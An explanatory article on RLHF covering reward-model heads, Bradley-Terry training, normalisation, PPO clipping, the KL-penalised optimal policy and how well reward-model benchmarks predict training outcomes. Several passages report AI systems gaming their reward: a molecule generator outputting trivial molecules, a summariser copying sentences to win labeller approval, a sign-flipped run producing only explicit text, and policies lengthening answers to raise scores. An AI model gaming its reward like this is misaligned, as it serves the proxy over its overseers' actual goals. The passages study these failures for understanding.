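# Reward Models and KL-Penalised Fine-Tuning in RLHF: Value Heads, Shared Actor-Critic Networks and Adaptive Penalties

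## How a reward model steers a language model during fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model toward goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. People compare responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. The language model then learns by trial and error to write responses that score higher. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, training also applies a KL penalty when the language model moves away from a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. Much of the skill in RLHF is in balancing this penalty against the reward.

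### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the tokens written so far as input and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

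In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt plus the tokens so far make up the state, the next token is the action, and a finished response is an episode. The policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state, and here the policy is the language model. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems for language models, uses the same description.

Text generation is an unusual reinforcement learning problem in two ways. The environment is deterministic, because choosing a token just adds it to the text, and the reward model scores only the complete response. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards relative to earlier ones, but RLHF code almost never does. Lambert explains in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the score applies to the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less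 credit.

### Log-probabilities and KL divergence

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. This product quickly becomes very small, so programs add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, a token with probability 0.1 has −2.30, and the two in a row have −3.00. Any language model can assign a log-probability to any text, including text generated by a different model, so two models can be compared on the same response.

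KL divergence turns that comparison into a measure of drift. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference model, π_ref, is the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and it gives each token 0.5. After some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. When the policy writes "yes", the log of its probability divided by the reference's is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. When it writes "no", the figure is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The policy writes "yes" nine times in ten, so the average is

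0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit that comes with natural logarithms. A single sample can give a negative number, as "no" does here, but the average never falls below zero and equals zero only when the two models agree. Direction matters too. Averaging over the reference model's samples instead, and putting its probability on top of the fraction, would give 0.51. RLHF normally averages over the policy's own samples.

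The KL penalty grows most when the policy shifts probability onto tokens that the reference model rates as nearly impossible. If the reference model gives "no" a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the divergence is about 2.8 nats. The log ratios add up across a response, and *DemoPSD* (2026) writes the divergence as the expected sum of per-token log ratios. Fifty tokens that each contribute 0.37 nats give a total of about 18 nats.

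### The policy gradient and PPO

Training has to adjust the policy's weights so that the expected reward goes up. The obstacle is that the reward depends on sampled text, and one cannot differentiate through the drawing of a token. The policy gradient gets round this with a line of algebra. Write R(y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y|x) R(y), summed over all possible responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

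∇J = Σ π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x),

which is an average over the policy's own samples. A program can therefore estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them, and differentiating the log-probabilities of the tokens they contain. The reward enters only as a number. It could come from a neural network, a unit test or a person, and the algebra would not change.

This estimate is noisy on its own. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled token, and learning depends on small differences between the pushes. Subtracting the reward expected in that state reduces the noise. Lambert proves that such a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided it does not depend on the action taken. The difference is called the advantage, the amount by which a token turned out better than expected. The update then raises the probability of tokens that led to more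 reward than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to less.

Generating text is slow, so it is more efficient to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. PPO accounts for the change in policy with the ratio w = π(token)/π_old(token), where π_old is the policy that sampled the batch. It maximises the average of min(w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where A is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2. A token with a positive advantage starts at w = 1, and gradient steps raise its ratio. Above 1.2, the objective is constant and the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio drops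 below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects it. On seven robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

π_old and π_ref are easy to confuse because both are earlier versions of the policy and each appears in a ratio with it. PPO replaces π_old at each new batch, whereas π_ref dates from before reinforcement learning began and in the standard set-up never changes. Clipping therefore restrains the change in each batch but not the total change. A token that starts at probability 0.10 and gains a fifth in each of ten batches ends at 0.62, without exceeding the limit in any batch. Only the KL penalty penalises the accumulated distance from π_ref. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*,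 the manual page for an open-source implementation, lists the two distances as separate measurements and cautions against confusing them. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which did somewhat worse than clipping (0.74 at best), but theirs measured distance from π_old, so the result does not apply to the penalty in RLHF.

### One iteration of the loop

A training run repeats the following round, usually thousands of times. The numbers follow a single response through it.

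1. The program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy writes a response to each.
3. The reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and returns the score, r. Suppose it is 2.0.
4. The policy and the reference model both run over the finished text, and each gives its log-probability. Suppose these are −41 under the policy and −47 under the reference. The response is 6 nats more likely under the policy than it was at the start. The reference model writes nothing itself in this loop; it only evaluates what the policy wrote.
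5. The program multiplies the 6 nats by the penalty coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the score. With β at 0.05, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. In PPO each token carries its own share of the penalty, and the score arrives at the last token.
6. A further network, the critic, has predicted at every token how much reward was still to come. If its prediction at the start of the response was 1.2, the response as a whole did 0.5 better than expected. The program works out an advantage for each token from such gaps.
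7. PPO takes several passes over the batch (four by default in the same trainer), updating the policy with the clipped objective and the critic toward more accurate predictions. The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

In the first round the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero and only the score matters. The penalty takes effect as the two diverge.

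Four networks take part, and two of them learn.

| Network | What it supplies | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | A probability for each possible next token | Trained |
| Critic | A prediction, at each token, of the reward still to come | Trained |
| Reference model, π_ref | Log-probabilities for the policy's tokens | Frozen |
| Reward model | One number for each complete response | Normally frozen |

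All four are commonly language models, so the arrangement needs a lot of computing resources. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). This helps explain the popularity of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the critic, samples several responses to the same prompt, and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

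### Origins and present use

Researchers applied a KL penalty to sequence models before they applied learned reward models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a small recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes were in excessively repeated runs. The researchers wrote a reward by hand from a textbook's rules of melody, such as staying in key, beginning on the tonic and not repeating notes too often. They knew that such rules capture only part of what makes a tune pleasant, and they wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs. So they froze one copy of the network and trained another to maximise r/c minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy, where r is the reward and c is a constant. Multiplying this by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of β. The idea came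 from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller earns reward but is penalised for departing from some prior behaviour.

Tuning nearly eliminated repeated notes, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies to the originals. A network trained on the rules alone, without being tied to the frozen copy, drifted until that copy assigned its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as for random choice among the 38 available actions. Training used a family of Q-learning algorithms, which learn a value for each action, whereas RLHF would later use policy gradients.

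The same paper contains an early case of a model gaming its reward. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, Jaques and colleagues noticed that the model could earn reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or an unbroken chain of carbon atoms. They patched the reward by hand, but the final model still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Its average score on one index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although that index was part of the reward.

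Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, kept the penalty from Jaques and colleagues but replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human choices. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Labellers picked the best of four candidate texts, and the reward model learned to predict their picks. PPO then trained the policy on the reward model's score minus the penalty for 2 million episodes, or roughly 1,950 rounds of the loop at 1,024 responses per batch.

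The method worked with very little data on stylistic tasks. The policy had to write 24-token continuations of book passages, with positive sentiment in one task and vivid physical description in the other. Training aimed for a drift of 10 nats on sentiment and 6 on description, or about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token, similar to the yes-and-no example above. With 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned policy to the untuned model 88% of the time on sentiment and 86% on description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

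For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the untuned model's 96% and 91% of the time, and to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, which is too good for a model of that size. The policy had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from the Reddit posts and 98% of the time from the news articles. A trivial program that copied the first three sentences of the text beat it on both datasets.

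Sentences copied from the article usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 of the fine-tuned model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 accurate, against 6 of 30 for the untuned model on each. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, and the instructions did not mention copying. This does not explain why labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking for copied text because it is quick to check. If so, the optimisation worked as intended but the labels measured the wrong thing, and changing β would not have fixed that.

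For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues also updated the reward model during the run, retraining it 19 times on fresh labels for the policy's latest outputs. They did this because a reward model trained only on the starting model's text becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from that model. Interleaving data collection with training made the system hard to debug and label quality hard to control, so they recommended collecting data in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

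"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that shows the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while optimising for the lowest possible ratings. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon produced only explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

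Today the source of the score depends on the task. For mathematics and code, a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run a test suite. This verifiable reward needs no learned reward model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced, and *DéjàQ* writes it as a reward of 0 or 1, minus β times the KL divergence, though Lambert observes that many such runs switch the penalty off. Learned reward models remain in use where no check exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code and, for tasks without a verifier, a reasoning model that estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. The general-purpose training in *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of learned reward model, because each has different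 weaknesses. Reward models may also be useful for tasks with checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the training recipe fixed and varied the prompts and the source of the reward, on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched verifiable rewards on mathematics. On open-ended tasks, gains required a reward model, and training with a verifier reached a plateau whatever the prompts.

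## The reward model: from comparisons to one number per response

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the transformer layers turn the text so far into a vector at each token, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the vector has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Their reward model replaces the final layer with a linear reward head, which multiplies each of the 1,280 entries by a weight and adds the results to give one number.

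The layers below the head start as a copy of the language model, because scoring text requires some grasp of language. The head starts with random weights. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code line by line, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d+1), where d is the length of the vector, and sets the constant term to 0. For a vector of 1,280 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.028.

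The reward model reads the prompt and the response as one text, and the head computes a number at every token. The program keeps only the number at the last token, because each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point and so only the last one reflects the whole response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) prints all the numbers for one summary of a Reddit post. They start at −4.87, are at −1.83 on the last word, rise to 0.24 on the closing question mark, and reach 0.65 on the end token, the special marker that closes a response. The program keeps the 0.65 as the score for the summary. The numbers at earlier tokens were almost always negative for every reward model and policy that the researchers checked. Training adjusts the output only at the last token, so the earlier numbers shouldn't be read as scores for the summary up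 to that point.

### Learning from comparisons

In an early version of the system built by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers rated each response from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, many ratings bunched at 7 and 8, and ratings drifted during a run as labellers got used to the policy's improving output. Comparisons avoid these problems, but they need a rule that connects a choice between two responses to a score for each.

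That rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P(1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so each comparison contributes

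loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the first summary 73% of the time. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. If the labeller picks the first summary, the loss is 0.31 and the update moves the two scores further apart. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is 1.31 and a much larger update moves them closer together.

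If a share p of labellers prefers the first response, the average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = p, so the best gap is the log of the odds that a labeller prefers that response. Labellers often disagree. When two of Ziegler's labellers each picked the best of the same four texts, they agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, against 25% for random choice. Small gaps are therefore often correct. But most comparisons have only one label, and a network that memorises its training pairs can keep reducing the loss by widening every gap. To avoid this, Ziegler and colleagues went through their labels only once. That became standard practice, though it may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under many settings, and eight of the 18 best were trained for two passes through the data.

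A reward model is well calibrated if people choose a response about 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%, and likewise for other predictions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration in published reward models and found that the well-calibrated ones also tended to pick the right response more often, although some models do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose among four responses, since most of the effort goes into reading the prompt and a labeller might as well judge several responses to it. The loss generalises directly:

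loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)) ],

where b is the response the labeller picked. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising the printed version would drive the chosen response's score down. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the predicted probability of choosing the first response is 0.48. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the pairwise loss above.

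### Fixing the zero point and the scale

Both losses depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine the zero point. The added constant can also differ between prompts. A score of 2.0 alone therefore does not indicate whether a response is good, and a response that scores 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on another.

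The zero point of the reward scores matters little for the policy gradient, because a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out of the advantage once the critic has learned it. It does matter when the system also uses a fixed score, such as −1 for a malformed response. The scale matters too, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

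Ziegler and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses. Hugging Face describes how the code does this. It sets a gain g to 1 and a bias b to 0, samples responses from the reference model, and measures the mean μ and standard deviation s of their scores. It then sets

g = 1/s and b = 0 − g·μ,

and from then on reports g × (raw score) + b. More generally, the numerator of g is the target standard deviation and the 0 in the second formula is the target mean. If the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, and a raw score of 7 becomes 2.0. A normalised score of 2.0 at last has a meaning: two standard deviations above what the reference model typically writes.

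The code normalises the reward model's output before reward-model training and again afterwards, because training changes the scale. This was especially useful in runs that repeatedly retrained the reward model, each time with a new random head, because each retraining would otherwise have changed the reward's zero point and the effective β. Normalisation does not remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt, because it applies the same gain and bias to the whole dataset.

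### Rules for malformed responses

The reward model scores any text, including kinds that no labeller saw, so most RLHF code supplements the score with a few hand-written rules.

In Ziegler's style tasks, the policy always wrote 24 tokens, so its text usually ended mid-sentence. The code cut the text at the first full stop at or after token 16. Labellers saw only truncated text, and the reward model scored the policy's text after the same truncation, so the leftover fragment did not affect the score. If there was no full stop in that range, the code replaced the reward model's score with −1. For summaries, the rule required a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

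After normalisation, −1 is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the reference model's ordinary responses would score lower, so the rule is fairly mild at the start of training. It gets stricter as the policy improves. Once well-formed responses average 2, a response without the full stop scores 3 points below that average.

Later systems let the policy end its response by writing an end token. Huang and colleagues read the score at that token, but a response that hits the length limit first doesn't have one. The head would still produce a score at the last word, but their Reddit example shows that this could be −4.63 or 0.24 depending on where the limit fell. They replace it with −1, which keeps meaningless scores out of training and encourages the policy to finish within the limit. A related bug comes from using the end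 token as padding, the filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length. Training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end tokens. The model then never learns to write one and often continues until the limit. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token, and their final policies did learn to stop.

Length can be a problem even when the response ends properly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, uses another rule, a penalty that grows linearly with length. Such rules work only against faults that someone has already noticed and can detect with a few lines of code.

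### Scoring text from a changing policy

More generally, the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the text that labellers judged. This problem, called distribution shift, has no such simple fix and is one reason for the KL penalty.

Another remedy is to keep labelling the policy's own responses during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries. They compared this online labelling with offline labelling, in which all the labels are for the reference model's responses and are collected before training starts. Halfway through an online run, they had collected 75% of the labels that remained to be collected at its start. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time adding a new head to a copy of the original language model and training it on all the labels collected so far.

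Online labelling made no difference on the style tasks, where evaluators split 50–50 on sentiment and 52–48 in favour of online on description. It seemed to help on summaries. The paper's introduction gives a 71% preference for the online policy on Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64%, along with 65% for news articles. The table is probably the safer source because it specifies the test, which used 1,024 texts for each dataset and decided each one by a majority of three labellers.

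Even 64% is weaker evidence than it looks, because each figure compares two trained policies, and separate runs of the same method can turn out quite differently. In the same table, the policy with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 on Reddit posts by 60 to 40, and the extra labels are unlikely to have done harm. The researchers also warned that the advantage of online labelling on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise. Online labelling may still matter more for summaries than for sentiment, because the reward model has more to learn about summaries, but this experiment does not establish that.

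Online labelling also made careless labellers harder to deal with, because by the time the labelling company identified one, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, which leaves time to check them before they are used. After each round of policy training, labellers label a batch of the new policy's responses, and the reward model is retrained on all the data so far. The reward model therefore falls behind the policy during each round and catches up when it is retrained.

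Many developers now download a reward model instead of collecting labels. *Rufus-Air* used an open model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collected no human labels. Such a reward model has not been trained on labelled responses from the policy, even its initial version, so the choice of prompts becomes important. The final run used prompts from an older dataset, HH-RLHF. Another candidate, HelpSteer3, had the widest average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but its complicated instructions made the policy's own responses hard for the reward model to score consistently.

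### Accuracy and usefulness for training

People usually choose which reward model to download by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. This assumes that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) already gave reason to doubt this, reporting that, among the top models, scores on the leading benchmark correlated negatively with the results of RLHF.

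Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2, and tested it against two uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, in six areas including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The first use was best-of-N sampling, which involves no training: a language model writes several responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven standard tests. The second use was PPO, with 17 reward models and β at 0.05. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but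 reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained without a separate reward model.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They were trained from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct, or on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The different starting model did more damage, and lowering β to 0.0325 did not close the gap. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, so a tokenizer mismatch cannot be the cause.

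Accuracy matters more for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. If a policy writes ten responses to a prompt and they all score between 0.50 and 0.51, every advantage is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the ranking is perfect.

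Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt. Their main theorem shows that the time needed to raise the average reward, true or predicted, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time 10 times longer. As a result, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one good response a very high score. Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and give another's nearly equal scores, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for every policy. This might explain the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found, though they did not test it.

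The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Since human evaluation is expensive, a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment and supplied the "true" reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by taking the true reward and squeezing the scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale. Four of the six show the pattern:

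| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' responses only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so, as Razin and colleagues note, the negative correlation with accuracy should not be assumed to hold in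 general.

High variance does not guarantee a good result either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not a matching rise in the true reward. Accuracy also matters more the longer training goes on. In the first experiment, training with a less accurate reward model could work better than training with the true reward over the first couple of passes, but the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. This is the overoptimisation that the KL penalty is meant to limit.

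Another weakness of accuracy is that it counts all errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) works out which errors affect training. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect. A wrong score for a poor response usually doesn't matter either, as long as the score is below the policy's current average, because training will lower the response's probability anyway.

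Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest case, policy-gradient training reinforces a response at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response is reinforced more than 17 times faster and soon dominates the policy's output. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the advantages are small, and training stalls. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this. By the same mechanism, scoring a bad but common response moderately too high can be harmful, even if the best response still scores higher.

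Shang and colleagues then tried to improve the benchmark measure by changing the accuracy formula to ignore errors in which all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small policies with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports similar figures for PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for its own ranking of reward models and 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives.

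A reward model can also choose the right response for a bad reason. Generative reward models make this visible because they write an explanation before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

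The explanations differed far more than the verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an explanation that missed the real reason, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example from the paper, a reward model prefers a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because the reply uses bullet points. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of offering comfort.

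Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its explanation was also sound. The sample is again small, and it includes reward models that the researchers had trained to give sound explanations. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, although the researchers checked its judgments against human annotators. The near-perfect correlation may not hold in a larger test, but the gap between the two training runs is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

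A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is little help in predicting how training will go. Reward variance and the measure from Shang and colleagues are more informative, but both require responses from the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend using the training recipe of the top model on the leaderboard to build a reward model that suits one's own policy and prompts, rather than simply downloading that model.

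## The KL penalty and the policy it makes optimal

Once the reward model is fixed, the score and the KL penalty together determine which policy is best. For a prompt x, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π, π_ref),

which is the expected score minus a charge of β for every nat of drift. This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore a reweighted reference model. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

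The proof is short. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything into one sum,

J(π) = Σ π [r − β log(π/π_ref)].

Taking −β outside the sum and moving r inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))].

The denominator equals Z times π\*, so

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when the KL divergence between π and π\* is zero. That happens when π = π\*, and J then equals β log Z. Throughout training, raising J is equivalent to reducing this divergence.

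### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.70, 0.25 × e = 0.68 and 0.05 × e³ = 1.00. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.38, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

| | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 3) | Average score | KL from π_ref |
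|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.003 nats |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 nats |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 2.98 nats |

At β = 10 the penalty is so large that the policy barely moves from the reference model. At β = 0.25 the policy writes C almost every time. At β = 1, always writing C would give a score of 3 and a penalty of log(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats, for a net score of 0. Staying at the reference model gives 0.40, and the mixture in the table gives 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87.

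At the optimum, every response has the same reward after the KL penalty. C scores 3, but the policy has made it 8.4 times more likely than it was, so the penalty subtracts 2.13. A scores 0, but the policy has made it less likely, so the penalty term adds 0.87. All three responses end up at 0.87, so moving probability from one to another gains nothing, and the advantages that drive the policy gradient are all zero.

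### Score scale and β

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Scores of 0, 2 and 6 at β = 2 give the same optimum as 0, 1 and 3 at β = 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the scores. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, with scores normalised to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's responses. At the optimum, one standard deviation of extra score would multiply a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, on news articles, and by about 3 × 10^14 on Reddit posts. The gap between two raw Bradley-Terry scores is the log of the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. With these scores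 and β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between the two responses are the reference model's odds times the labellers' odds. At β = 0.05, they are the reference model's odds times the labellers' odds raised to the 20th power.

Trained policies usually earn less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL. Ziegler and colleagues measured this gap using a reward they knew exactly, the log odds that a review classifier assigned to a text being positive. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward available at each KL. After 2 million episodes, PPO was still well below that estimate, though longer training largely closed the gap. This way of estimating the optimum works only when the KL is modest. At 10 nats, a typical response from the optimal policy is about 22,000 times less likely under the reference model, so even a large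 sample from it may not contain one.

### Spreading the penalty over tokens

The formula treats a response as a single choice, but PPO needs a reward at every token. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the penalty splits into one term per token. Each token receives −β times its own log ratio, and the last token also receives the score.

Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code includes an example with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would", after one policy update. The table uses their log-probabilities, a score of 0.4 and β = 0.15, the starting value in the code.

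| Token | log π_ref | log π | Log ratio | −β × log ratio | Score | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The rewards add up to 0.361, which is the score minus 0.15 times the total log ratio of 0.261. The text by Huang and colleagues omits the minus sign, so taken literally it adds β times the log ratio to the score, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model.

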